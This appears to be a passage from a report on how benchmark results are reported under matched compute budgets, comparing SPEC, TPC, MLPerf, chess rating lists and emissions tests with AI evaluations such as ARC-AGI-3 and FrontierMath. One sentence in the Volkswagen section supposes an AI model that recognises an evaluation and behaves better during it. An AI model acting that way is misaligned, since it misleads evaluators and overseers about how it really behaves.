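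SPEC defines two scores that differ in how much tuning they allow. For the base score, the tester must use the same compiler flags for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language, apart from a few flags needed to make a program run at all. For the peak score, the tester may choose different flags for each program. The base rules also bar testers from recompiling a program using information from an earlier run, and from telling the compiler to assume a convenient property of the program that it hasn't checked. The base score represents a user who cares about speed but doesn't want to spend time tuning every program. Anyone who publishes a peak score on SPEC's website must publish the base score too.

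Unofficial estimates on jia.je show how much one compiler flag can affect results. They are for an Intel Xeon E5-2680 v4 processor running the ten integer programs of the older SPEC CPU 2017. The second column adds a flag for link-time optimization, which lets the compiler improve a program as a whole instead of file by file.

| Program | Plain setting | With link-time optimization |
|---|---|---|
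| mcf (route planning) | 3.74 | 4.46 |
| deepsjeng (chess) | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| perlbench (text processing) | 4.72 | 4.57 |
| All ten programs | 4.39 | 4.59 |

The flag raises the processor's overall score by 4.6%, so a rival that scored 4.50 would beat it without the flag but lose to it with the flag. The flag speeds up mcf by 19% but slows perlbench by 3%. Both are written in C, so a base tester has to use the flag for both or for neither. A peak tester could turn it off for perlbench alone, which would raise the overall score from 4.59 to 4.60. The difference is tiny here because there are only two settings, and a vendor with dozens of flags has more to gain.

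An AI developer who picks the best reasoning effort separately for each benchmark is in effect reporting a peak score. Developers rarely report a base score alongside it.

SPEC's disclosure rule is that a published result must come with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. That includes the flags, any system services that the tester shut down, and even which memory sockets were full if that affects speed. SPEC illustrates the duty with an imaginary company whose standard installation script makes 278 undocumented changes, 34 of which no one remembers. The tester still has to find and document every change that affects performance. SPEC dryly suggests starting from a clean installation. (AI harnesses, which grow by similar accretion, could use the same advice.)

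Testers also can't report only their fastest run. They must either run each program three times and report the median, or run it twice and report the slower time. The tested system's parts must be on general sale within three months of publication. If the finished product is more than 1.75% slower than the pre-release version tested, the tester must publish a new result.

SPEC's checking is weaker than this detail suggests. SPEC employs no independent auditor and says it assumes the tester is honest. Other members review results before SPEC publishes them on its website, but a tester may publish elsewhere without review. SPEC can investigate a doubtful result and demand a new test.

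The main way to cheat is with what SPEC calls a benchmark special, an optimization tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that it does little for real programs. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reports that in February 2024 SPEC added a warning note to more than 2,000 SPEC CPU 2017 results because Intel's compiler appeared to contain such an optimization. Some of those scores had been available to buyers for years. The 2026 rules define benchmark specials more precisely. An optimization counts as one if it is triggered by the name of a SPEC program. A vendor can defend an optimization by showing that it speeds up part of an independently written, real program by more than 1.75%, comparing the medians of ten runs with and without it.

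SPEC allows vendors to try large numbers of compiler flags to find the best ones. It fixes the conditions of the run but does not limit how much effort a vendor puts into preparing for it. Similarly, if an AI tester gives every model the same token budget, the comparison can still be unequal because one developer may have spent months tuning its harness for the benchmark.

### A price beside the score

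A company can raise its database speed score by buying more hardware, so the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) requires it to report the system's price along with the speed. The council's TPC-C benchmark simulates a business that takes and delivers orders. Faster systems must be tested with more simulated users and a larger database. Each result includes the number of transactions per minute, called tpmC, and the cost of the whole system divided by its tpmC.

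A TPC report (1998) gives a speed of 20,170.63 tpmC for a system costing $2,224,842.20, or $110.30 per tpmC. If the company had doubled its hardware at double the cost and gained 60% in speed, it could have advertised 32,273 tpmC, but buyers would also have seen the price rise to $137.88 per tpmC.

The price is only comparable if everyone calculates it the same way. The 1998 report counted costs over five years, while Unisys' *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2005) counted them over three. Even if nothing else had changed, the three-year figure would be lower because it leaves out two years of maintenance. The TPC now has a separate pricing standard that includes methods for one-year, one-month and pay-as-you-go pricing. AI testers who report costs in dollars must similarly decide how to treat discounts for cached text and introductory prices, and so far each decides independently.

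The TPC has the strictest checks of any body described here. Before publication, a certified auditor verifies the configuration, how the company ran the test and the pricing model, and the report includes the auditor's name. New results then spend sixty days under review, according to the opening page of Fujitsu's *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2008). The full report can run to hundreds of pages. The process is expensive, and preparing a result can take months.

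Audits did not prevent "benchmark specials", which are features added mainly to raise a benchmark score. In 1993 a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding one to its database for an earlier TPC benchmark, and the TPC responded by banning them. An auditor can confirm that a company followed the rules, but this helps little when the rules allow features that are useless to customers.

### Work per watt

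A buyer who pays for electricity wants to know how much work a server does for each watt, and the answer depends on how busy the server is. SPEC's benchmark for this, SPECpower_ssj2008, begins with a calibration phase that finds the most work the server can do. The tester then measures work and power at 100% of that load, at 90%, and so on down to idle, which makes eleven levels in all. Legit Reviews' *SPEC releases power-performance benchmark for servers* gives the reason, which is that the load on a real server varies a lot over days and weeks. The score is

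overall work per watt = (sum of operations per second at all levels) / (sum of average watts at all levels)

One Sun server, for example, performed 244,832 operations per second at full load while drawing 226 watts, or 1,083 operations per watt. Its overall score was 600, so a buyer who saw only the full-load figure would overestimate its efficiency in mixed use by about 80%.

The Sun figures come from *Some observations on the SPECpower_ssj2008* (2009), a blog post that also describes how installing less memory can raise the score, because memory uses power. Sun had tested the same model with 8 GB and with 32 GB. The post criticizes the benchmark for not penalizing servers that have too little memory, and calls for mandatory memory sizes. IT Jungle (2008) noted that the test also hardly uses storage or the network, so the score shows little about a server that mainly moves files.

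An earlier post on the same blog, *Some thoughts about SPECpower_ssj2008* (2007), suggests making power consumption a compulsory part of every benchmark result, which would be better than a separate efficiency test. Vendors could then no longer report only the power use of a machine stripped down to save power and only the speed of another built with 3,500 hard disks to set a record, because they would have to report both numbers for each machine. The same idea applies well to AI. If a developer reports its best score from an expensive setting and its best price from a cheap one, a buyer can't get that score at that price.

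MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast computers run AI models. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* says that every company in the closed division must use the same model as the reference version, while companies in the open division may use a different model or retrain the given one. AIwire (2025) adds that the closed division also fixes the input data, its preparation and the required accuracy, and that open results are not directly comparable. If a company found a model that was just as accurate with half the arithmetic, its chips could look up to twice as fast in the open division without being any better. In the closed division, differences in speed can come only from the hardware and the software that runs the model.

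Companies submit source code and logs along with their results, and their systems have to pass compliance tests. A committee, mostly working-group chairs and MLCommons officers, oversees the review. Companies can still quote unreviewed results, but they must label them. For instance, a footnote in Dell Technologies' *Multinode Performance of Dell PowerEdge Servers with MLPerf™ Training v1.1* marks one result as not verified by MLCommons. Review can't correct for selection, however, so a company can still give a flattering picture of its chips by submitting valid results only for the benchmarks on which they do well.

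MLPerf's power measurements cover the whole system. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference v2.0* (2022) requires testers to measure power at the wall socket with software from MLPerf's power group, which SPEC (2024) says was developed with SPEC's measurement tool. According to *MLPerf Power* (2024), 20 organizations worked on the rules, which cover devices from microwatts to megawatts. MLCommons (2021) released 864 power results in the first round that included them. But reporting power is optional, so a company with an inefficient product can leave the figure out, and an average over the published results would probably overstate how efficient products are.

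SPEC lets companies estimate a SPEC CPU speed score if they label it as an estimate, but it doesn't let them estimate energy use, because individual chips of the same type differ too much. It also forbids energy figures for computers rented over the internet. The same rule in AI testing would exclude energy figures for nearly every test of a closed model.

### Thinking time in chess

Chess programs play better with more time, so a rating means little unless the time is fixed. The volunteers who run the Computer Chess Rating Lists, or CCRL, give each program 15 minutes for 40 moves. But they play the games on their own computers, some of which are much faster than others, so the same 15 minutes can allow different amounts of computation.

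To correct for this, they define the time limit on a reference processor, now an Intel i7-4770K. Each volunteer times a standard program on his or her own computer and adjusts the limit to match. An older version of the rule used a program called Crafty and the formula

T = 40 · s / 48

where s is the number of seconds Crafty takes to finish its speed test and T is the number of minutes allowed for 40 moves. A computer that takes 55 seconds gets 46 minutes. The fastest machine on CCRL's list at the time took 28 seconds and would get 23 minutes, while an old Pentium 4 that took 68 seconds would get 57. The clock times differ by a factor of 2.4, but a program searches a similar number of positions on each computer. CCRL thus matches computation rather than time, which outside testers can't do for closed AI models.

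The method also works as hardware improves. CCRL's limit went from 40 minutes on an Athlon processor to 15 minutes when the reference computer got faster. In the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, a tester describes a modern computer playing 40 moves in 15 minutes and an older one taking 32 minutes, both for the same list.

CCRL also bars programs from thinking during the opponent's turn or learning from earlier games, and it gives them equal memory for storing positions. Programs must use general-purpose opening books (lists of prepared moves) instead of their own, and any program that can't switch off its own book is excluded. This stops anyone from cheating by preparing openings against particular rivals. The Swedish SSDF list sometimes allows programs to use their own books. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports that Rebel 16.2 earned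 a rating of 3544, 5 points behind Stockfish 12, using an opening book made by a specialist. AI testers similarly have to choose between using a common harness for all models and allowing each model its own.

CCRL does not equalize the number of processors. If a program can use eight at once, CCRL counts that as the program's own advantage and even allows it extra memory. The top entry in the CCRL (2026) blitz list of 16 May is "Stockfish 17.1 64-bit 8CPU", where "8CPU" means eight processors, with a rating of 3792 and a margin of error of about 10 points. The list is based on nearly two million games between 2,782 programs. Testers run the games instead of the developers, so no one has to trust a developer's own report.

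CCRL's method has a weakness: calibrating with a single program, Stockfish 10, assumes that a faster computer speeds up every program equally. If a new processor has instructions that help another program more than they help Stockfish 10, that program gets a larger compute budget than its rivals, and the calibration doesn't detect it. Budgets have also differed because CCRL changed its time limits. Ferdy explains in *CCRL Blitz conditions* that from January 2020 the blitz list moved from 40 moves in 2 minutes to 2 minutes for the whole game plus 1 second per move. CCRL put games under both rules into one list, so older and newer programs were rated with somewhat different budgets.

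### Cars and household appliances

To measure fuel use and emissions, laboratories run a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. For years Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which covered 11 km in about 20 minutes, at an average of 34 km/h and with very gentle acceleration. Every car drove the same cycle, but the rules gave manufacturers a lot of freedom in how they prepared the car. They could pump up the tyres, tape over gaps in the bodywork and leave off heavy options.

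The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new European cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the test in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. A car rated at 5 litres per 100 km in 2015 would have used about 7.1. The gap varied between manufacturers, so buyers could not rely on the test figures even to compare models. In 2017 Europe began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, or WLTP. It covers 23 km in 30 minutes, reaches higher speeds, and leaves less room for special preparation.

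In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. A longer test cycle would not have prevented this. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board, and Europe has since added a road test. The closest equivalent in AI would be a model that recognizes an evaluation and behaves better during it. Matching compute budgets would not expose this, and repeating the same test would give the same misleading result.

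Appliance labels show resource use next to a simple grade. The European Union's label for a refrigerator gives a letter from A to G and the electricity the appliance uses in a year under standard conditions. Manufacturers do the tests, and national authorities check samples. In 2010 the Australian consumer group Choice found that some LG refrigerators switched to an energy-saving mode at the room temperature used in the standard test, a smaller-scale version of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

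Even a test run honestly can favour one design. Europe's label for vacuum cleaners relied on tests with an empty dust container, and the manufacturer Dyson objected that this favoured cleaners that lose suction as they fill up. An EU court struck down the label rules in 2018. Grades also become less useful as products improve. By 2021 so many refrigerators had reached the grades from A+ to A+++ that the EU went back to a scale from A to G and made the top grade almost impossible to reach. AI benchmarks have the same problem when the best models all score close to 100%, but they reach that point faster than refrigerators, which took decades.

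### Counterparts in AI testing

| Device | Use in other fields | Nearest counterpart in AI testing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conditions | The FTC's load, frequency range and distortion limit | The same token cap and harness for every model, as in AISI's study | Agreement between testers on the cap |
| Two divisions | SPEC's base and peak, MLPerf's closed and open | A common harness and the developer's own, as at ARC Prize | A rule that the second score may not appear without the first |
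| Resource use beside the score | The TPC's price per tpmC, the electricity figure on a refrigerator | Average cost per task, as in GDPx | A common way to price cached text and discounts |
| Graded levels | SPECpower's eleven loads | An inference scaling curve | A known maximum |
| Scaling to a reference | CCRL's reference processor | Counting arithmetic operations in place of tokens | Public figures for the size of the leading models |
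| Audit | The TPC's certified auditors | Outside testers such as AISI | Enough time and access before release |

The lack of a maximum is the most serious of these gaps. SPECpower can define half load because its calibration run measures full load, but there is no agreed maximum useful compute budget for an AI system. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the results gave no maximum from which to calculate half. An AI version of a base score would therefore need a more or less arbitrary budget, and one that suited this year's models would stop next year's while they were still improving.

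Most of the other fields hold the quality of the work constant when they compare products. SPEC, which publishes processor benchmarks, rejects a run whose output falls outside the accepted range, so each published time is for the same finished job. AI testers can't easily do the same, because a model may never solve a given task, whereas a processor that can run a program will eventually finish it.

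AI models and prices also change much faster than these bodies revise their rules. The FTC took more than three and a half years from opening its review to putting the new amplifier rule into effect, and nine years passed between SPEC CPU 2017 and SPEC CPU 2026. The six models in AISI's main experiment came out within about ten months of one another. Pricing a system over three years, as Unisys did, makes sense for a database server but hardly for a model whose price may double after an introductory period. SPEC judges a result by whether a later buyer can obtain the same parts and repeat it, which isn't possible once a developer changes or withdraws the model. An outside check of a closed model has to happen while the model is still available, and a sixty-day review could take up a good part of that time.

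CCRL's practice is probably the easiest to adapt. Its volunteers chose a budget, stated it at the top of the list, and changed the reference computer when the old one went out of date. AI testers could similarly start with two or three standard token budgets. They could add a larger one every year or so and keep running new models at the old ones. New scores would then be comparable with earlier ones at the same budget, although each new model would cost more to test.

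## How have developers and independent testers reported results on matched budgets?

CCRL prints its time limit at the top of its chess ratings. The nearest equivalent on the release page for GPT-6 Astra is a line below the score tables, where OpenAI says its scores are "the maximum at any effort". In SPEC's terms, these are peak scores. OpenAI doesn't list which effort setting produced each one, and the tables have no column for tokens or dollars. Independent testers usually disclose more, but each follows its own rule, so scores from different testers are seldom comparable.

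### Limits in the footnotes

The footnotes give some of Astra's budget, which matters most for the cybersecurity tests. One test asks a model to exploit 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI says in a footnote that Sol's score is an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. With that figure, Astra's lead shrinks from 33.5 points to 27.5, and its score is 3.4 times Sol's instead of 7 times. Astra is still well ahead, but a rate of progress calculated from the two headline scores would be too high.

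On ExploitGym, another test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for Astra and Sol but mentions no such change for the Claude models. Sol scored 30.3%, and a version of Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards scored 30.4%. OpenAI says its models are fast enough for the time limit to have little impact. That may well be true, but the scores differ by only 0.1 points, so even a small effect could determine which model scored higher.

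Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gave the number of attempts for its prompt injection tests and whether extended reasoning was on, which is better practice. Capability scores are harder to match across companies. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own table, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. OpenAI's September table had Fable 5.1 at 31.4% on a benchmark of the same name, 20 points lower about two months earlier. A reader would need the effort setting, turn limit and scoring rule behind both Fable scores before crediting the gain to the new model.

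Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no inference budget. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Tom's Hardware reports an outside tester's figure of $7.76 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that running the whole index on xAI's Grok 4.3 cost $395, about 20% less than on the previous model, even though Grok 4.3 wrote more output tokens.

### GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4

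GPT-5.5 appears to improve slightly on GPT-5.4 when each model runs at its maximum setting, and much more when both use the same number of tokens. The table gives some of the scores OpenAI published when it released GPT-5.5. The Pro versions use more inference compute on each question.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain (points) | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
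| BrowseComp (web research) | 82.7% | 84.4% | 1.7 | 89.3% | 90.1% | 0.8 |
| CyberGym (security flaws) | 79.0% | 81.8% | 2.8 | – | – | – |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 47.6% | 51.7% | 4.1 | 50.0% | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 27.1% | 35.4% | 8.3 | 38.0% | 39.6% | 1.6 |

OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5 often gets better results with fewer tokens and fewer retries. If so, a comparison at maximum settings gives GPT-5.4 the larger budget, and limiting it to the number of tokens GPT-5.5 used would lower its score. For example, if GPT-5.5 needed half as many tokens on FrontierMath, halving GPT-5.4's budget to match would lower its score by about 3.6 points, based on the slope AISI measured there of about 12 points per tenfold increase in budget. GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 on Tiers 1–3 would then be about 7.7 points instead of 4.1.

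The Pro columns fit this account, since the newer model's lead is smaller on all three tests with Pro scores when both models have more compute. The evidence from Tier 4 is weak, because the standard scores correspond to 13 and 17 problems out of 48 and the Pro versions differ by less than one problem.

The table can also mislead readers who pick one score per generation. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38.0% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 scored 35.4%, so a reader who overlooked the word "Pro" would conclude that the newer model was worse at hard mathematics.

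A comparison at maximum settings is useful to a safety tester who wants to know the most a model can do, and GPT-5.5 changed little there. For someone paying by the token, the equal-token comparison is more relevant, and it shows a larger change.

### Sixty-four samples, and a team of models

An earlier dispute was over the number of answers sampled per problem. In February 2025, xAI published a chart of scores on the AIME mathematics exam that showed its Grok 3 reasoning models ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini. The Grok 3 bars included scores from a majority vote over 64 answers to each problem, while the o3-mini bar showed single answers. OpenAI employees objected, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. With one answer per problem, the Grok 3 models scored below o3-mini set to high reasoning effort.

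In OpenAI's own o1 results, such a vote raised the score on an earlier AIME by about 9 points. Voting is a legitimate way to use a model and, unlike the success rate at 64 attempts, needs no outside check of the answers. xAI's mistake was applying the vote to only one side of the comparison in its chart.

Comparisons between single models and Fugu, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, raise a harder version of the problem. Fugu is a model trained to direct a team of other companies' models, sending each task to whichever seems best suited. Business Standard set the stronger version, Fugu Ultra, beside Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, using each company's own figures:

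| Test | Claude Mythos | Fugu Ultra | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 80.3% | 73.7% | 62.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.4% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64.7% (with tools) | 50.0% (text only) | 54.7% (with tools) |

The last row can't be used to compare Fugu with the other two systems, because they had tools and Fugu did not. The Terminal-Bench row is little better, because Fugu's lead depends on which Mythos score is used. Fugu leads by 1.7 points in the table, but it would trail by 10 points against Anthropic's other score for Mythos on version 2.1, the 92.1% that Buntz cited.

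Even where the settings look alike, matching attempts does not match compute. One attempt by Fugu may include calls to several large models. Adding up tokens is awkward, since the models on the team differ in size and in how they divide text, so dollars are the most practical unit. The article gives no costs. If Fugu Ultra costs three times as much per question as Mythos, the fair rival to its 95.5% on GPQA Diamond is Mythos with a vote over three answers, and a lead of 0.9 points might not survive that. (A buyer can reasonably reply that Fugu is one product with one price. That is a good reason to compare products by price, but not to credit Fugu with more intelligence than the models it calls.)

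### ARC Prize's two harnesses

ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, reports each score with its cost, partly because costs can vary so much. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at about $20,000 per task, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*. Spending about 100 times as much raised the score by 12 points.

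ARC Prize now caps spending at $10,000 for a run through a whole evaluation set. It calculates costs from retail prices and uses a single run. The o3 preview would have reached that cap after 50 tasks at its lower compute setting and halfway through the first task at its higher one.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported twelve results for Astra, one for each combination of six effort settings and two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, and the score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's features for managing memory. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

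| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The effort setting is a poor guide to spending. In both harnesses, the highest effort setting costs the least and the no-effort setting costs the most, probably because a model that does more reasoning about each move finishes the game in fewer moves. A tester who tried to match two models' budgets by using the same effort setting could end up with unequal budgets and be wrong about which model had the larger one.

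All twelve runs also cost more than $10,000. ARC Prize does not explain the exception in its announcement. Since each figure comes from one run, small differences such as the one between 98.4% and 98.6% are not meaningful, and the odd dip at low effort in the Standard harness may be partly due to chance.

The harness affected Astra's score far more than the effort setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness, and it cost less to run. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast, so the gain did not come from a larger budget. The Standard harness made Astra use tokens to rederive what it had already worked out.

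*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its customers use.

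ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, which ARC Prize thinks should be enough for a truly general intelligence. I find both positions reasonable, but sharing an interface makes the comparison less even than it seems, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when that reasoning is discarded than a model trained to write good notes.

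OpenAI's release table put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different tests, because Sol's was obtained with the Standard harness and Astra's was not. OpenAI mentions the harness in a footnote, and TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage repeated the two figures without that caveat. The comparable scores, both from the Standard harness, are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

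No equally comparable pair of scores exists for the developer's harness, because Sol's 38.3% is for the public games and Astra's 99.9% is for the semi-private set, which ARC Prize shows only to the companies whose models it tests. It is unclear whether Sol would score higher or lower on the semi-private set. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder, but in the official harness Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

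### Epoch AI's $300 per problem

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget fixed in advance at $300 and 72 hours of working time. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. A tool shows the agent how much of its budget remains, as METR recommends.

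GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems, for $218 and $247, and four other models solved none. This difference is weak evidence by itself that Astra is better, because equally good models would fairly often produce it by chance. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied agent setups. It excludes these from the score, but they strengthen the evidence.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
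|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solved the first two problems every time, so those solutions were not luck. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, so none would have counted in the benchmark run. With a $200 cap, Astra would have scored zero in that run, unless the tighter limit had made it work more cheaply. With a $1,400 cap and several attempts, it could have scored 5 of 68, or 7%. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so the three extra solutions cost about $67,000 each, including the failures.

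A price cut could also change the score. GPT-6.2 Astra, which leads GDPx according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra did at release. At the lower price, the $363 solution to problem 548 would have cost about $290, which is within the $300 limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) partly addresses this problem. If a model's prices aren't public at the time of testing, Epoch AI recalculates the costs later and counts only solutions that cost $300 or less.

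These scores can't be compared with the results AI companies announce. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. OpenAI's rate looks much better than 3%, but Epoch AI notes that companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their results, including how much compute they used. Epoch AI's $300 also has to cover both finding a proof and writing it in Lean. In one earlier case, an OpenAI model's proof ran to 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model might find a proof for $100 and still fail because the remaining $200 doesn't cover writing it in Lean.

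### A much larger budget for MirrorCode

MirrorCode, the test of rebuilding whole programs, has far looser limits. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many other coding benchmarks stop at about $1 to $10 per task, even when the work would take a person weeks. The $2,600 run described earlier was one of MirrorCode's largest, but that figure was the run's cost, not a limit.

For the public leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and 7 days per attempt and averages three attempts. The original paper allowed 1 billion tokens, with more for the largest programs, set no time limit, and used more programs and programming languages. The 19-day run could not have finished within the leaderboard's 7-day limit. Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a 56% solve rate for Claude Opus 4.7. That score predates any such change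 a later reader might see on the leaderboard, so its date alone doesn't show which rules applied.

The cost of using all 10 billion tokens depends on the model. If almost all of them are cached text, they would cost about $10,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price of $1 per million cached tokens, more than 30 times the dollar limit on an Erdős problem. A model at a tenth of that price could use the same number of tokens for $1,000.

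Results also depend on how strictly a tester defines success. MirrorCode counts a program as rebuilt only if it passes every test. The best versions of the bioinformatics toolkit that Opus 4.7 rebuilt for $251 passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so the run failed under the official rule. Any cost per success for MirrorCode depends on this rule.

### Caps that differ by model

Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same set of tests and publishes one index score with an average cost per task. It scores only first attempts, averaged over one to five runs depending on the test. Turn limits differ between tests, from 50 for AutomationBench to 500 for a set of long office projects. A reasoning model may write as many tokens per answer as its developer allows, while a model without reasoning is limited to 16,384 tokens. The budgets are therefore unequal by design, and readers can see by how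 much from the published cost.

Artificial Analysis calculates that cost by multiplying the tokens by their prices, but it estimates the discount for cached text from its own live measurements instead of the test run, so the figure is closer to what a typical user would pay than to the actual bill. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, it divided the total cost by the number of tasks, but its later definition uses a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 of the index has about 5,150 questions and tasks, of which 3,000 are short factual questions that carry 15% of the weight. In a simple average, those cheap questions would count for more than half of the tasks and lower the cost per task for every model.

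Testing has become more expensive with reasoning models. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 to test 12 reasoning models, or roughly $430 each, and $2,400 to test more than 80 non-reasoning models, or less than $30 each.

When two models have the same index score, their costs can be compared directly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index, and Artificial Analysis put their costs at $3.26 and $7.63 per task, respectively.

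In its September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, looked for an American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and compared their costs. It found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average. This was useful to know because DeepSeek had a reputation for being cheap, and a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per task. But the finding holds only for prices at the time, since a 35% price cut by DeepSeek would have erased the difference without any change to either model.

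The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from researchers at Princeton University, plots accuracy against cost in dollars and treats the harness as part of the system being tested. Its 2025 paper covers nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or under $2 each. That budget works well for comparing many combinations of model and harness, but it is far too small to show what any of them could do on a task like those in MirrorCode.

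### Equal hours, unequal bills

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matched budgets by time. The researchers ran seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, three times each, with limits of 2 to 12 hours depending on the task. All the models used Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness.

The time limits were equal, but the average cost per task ranged from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had the highest score for the best of three runs, 0.790 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per task. For the price of one Opus run, a user could have run GPT-5.5 five times and kept the best result, which might well have closed a gap of 0.018. (The costs ignore discounts for cached text, so they are too high for every model, and probably by different amounts.)

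The gap between the strongest and weakest models also depended on the number of attempts. It was 0.237 for the average of three runs and 0.122 for the best of three. The weaker models could reach good solutions but did so less reliably.

The winning model ran in its own developer's harness, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues checked this by running two of them, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code, in their native harnesses. Both became more consistent from run to run, but their best scores hardly changed and the order of the models stayed the same. This answers the concern for those two models, but the other four were not tested in their native harnesses. Some of the researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat-2.0, but that model came sixth, which does not suggest much favouritism.

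### Which pairs can be compared?

The table puts the main practices side by side.

| Tester and test | Unit | Cap or curve | Harness | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra release | Differs by test | Best score at any effort | Differs by test | Stated for some tests |
| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-3 | Dollars | A score and cost at each effort setting, with a stated cap of $10,000 | Common and developer's own | One run |
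| Epoch AI, FrontierMath Erdős | Dollars and hours | $300 and 72 hours per problem | Common | One |
| Epoch AI, MirrorCode leaderboard | Tokens and days | 10 billion tokens and 7 days | Common | Average of three |
| Artificial Analysis, index | Turns and output tokens, with cost reported | Caps differ by test and model | Common | First attempts, averaged over one to five runs |
| Li and colleagues | Hours, with cost reported | 2 to 12 hours | Common, with a check of two models in their own | Average and best of three |

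No two rows agree in every column, so a pair of scores from different rows is hardly ever a comparison of models. Scores from the same row are usually safe, as long as the tester hasn't changed the test in the meantime. (AISI kept its cap of 2.5 million tokens on its published cyber trend for that reason.) The Artificial Analysis index shows what a change can do. Its scores for the same two models come from three versions that were all in use within about three months:

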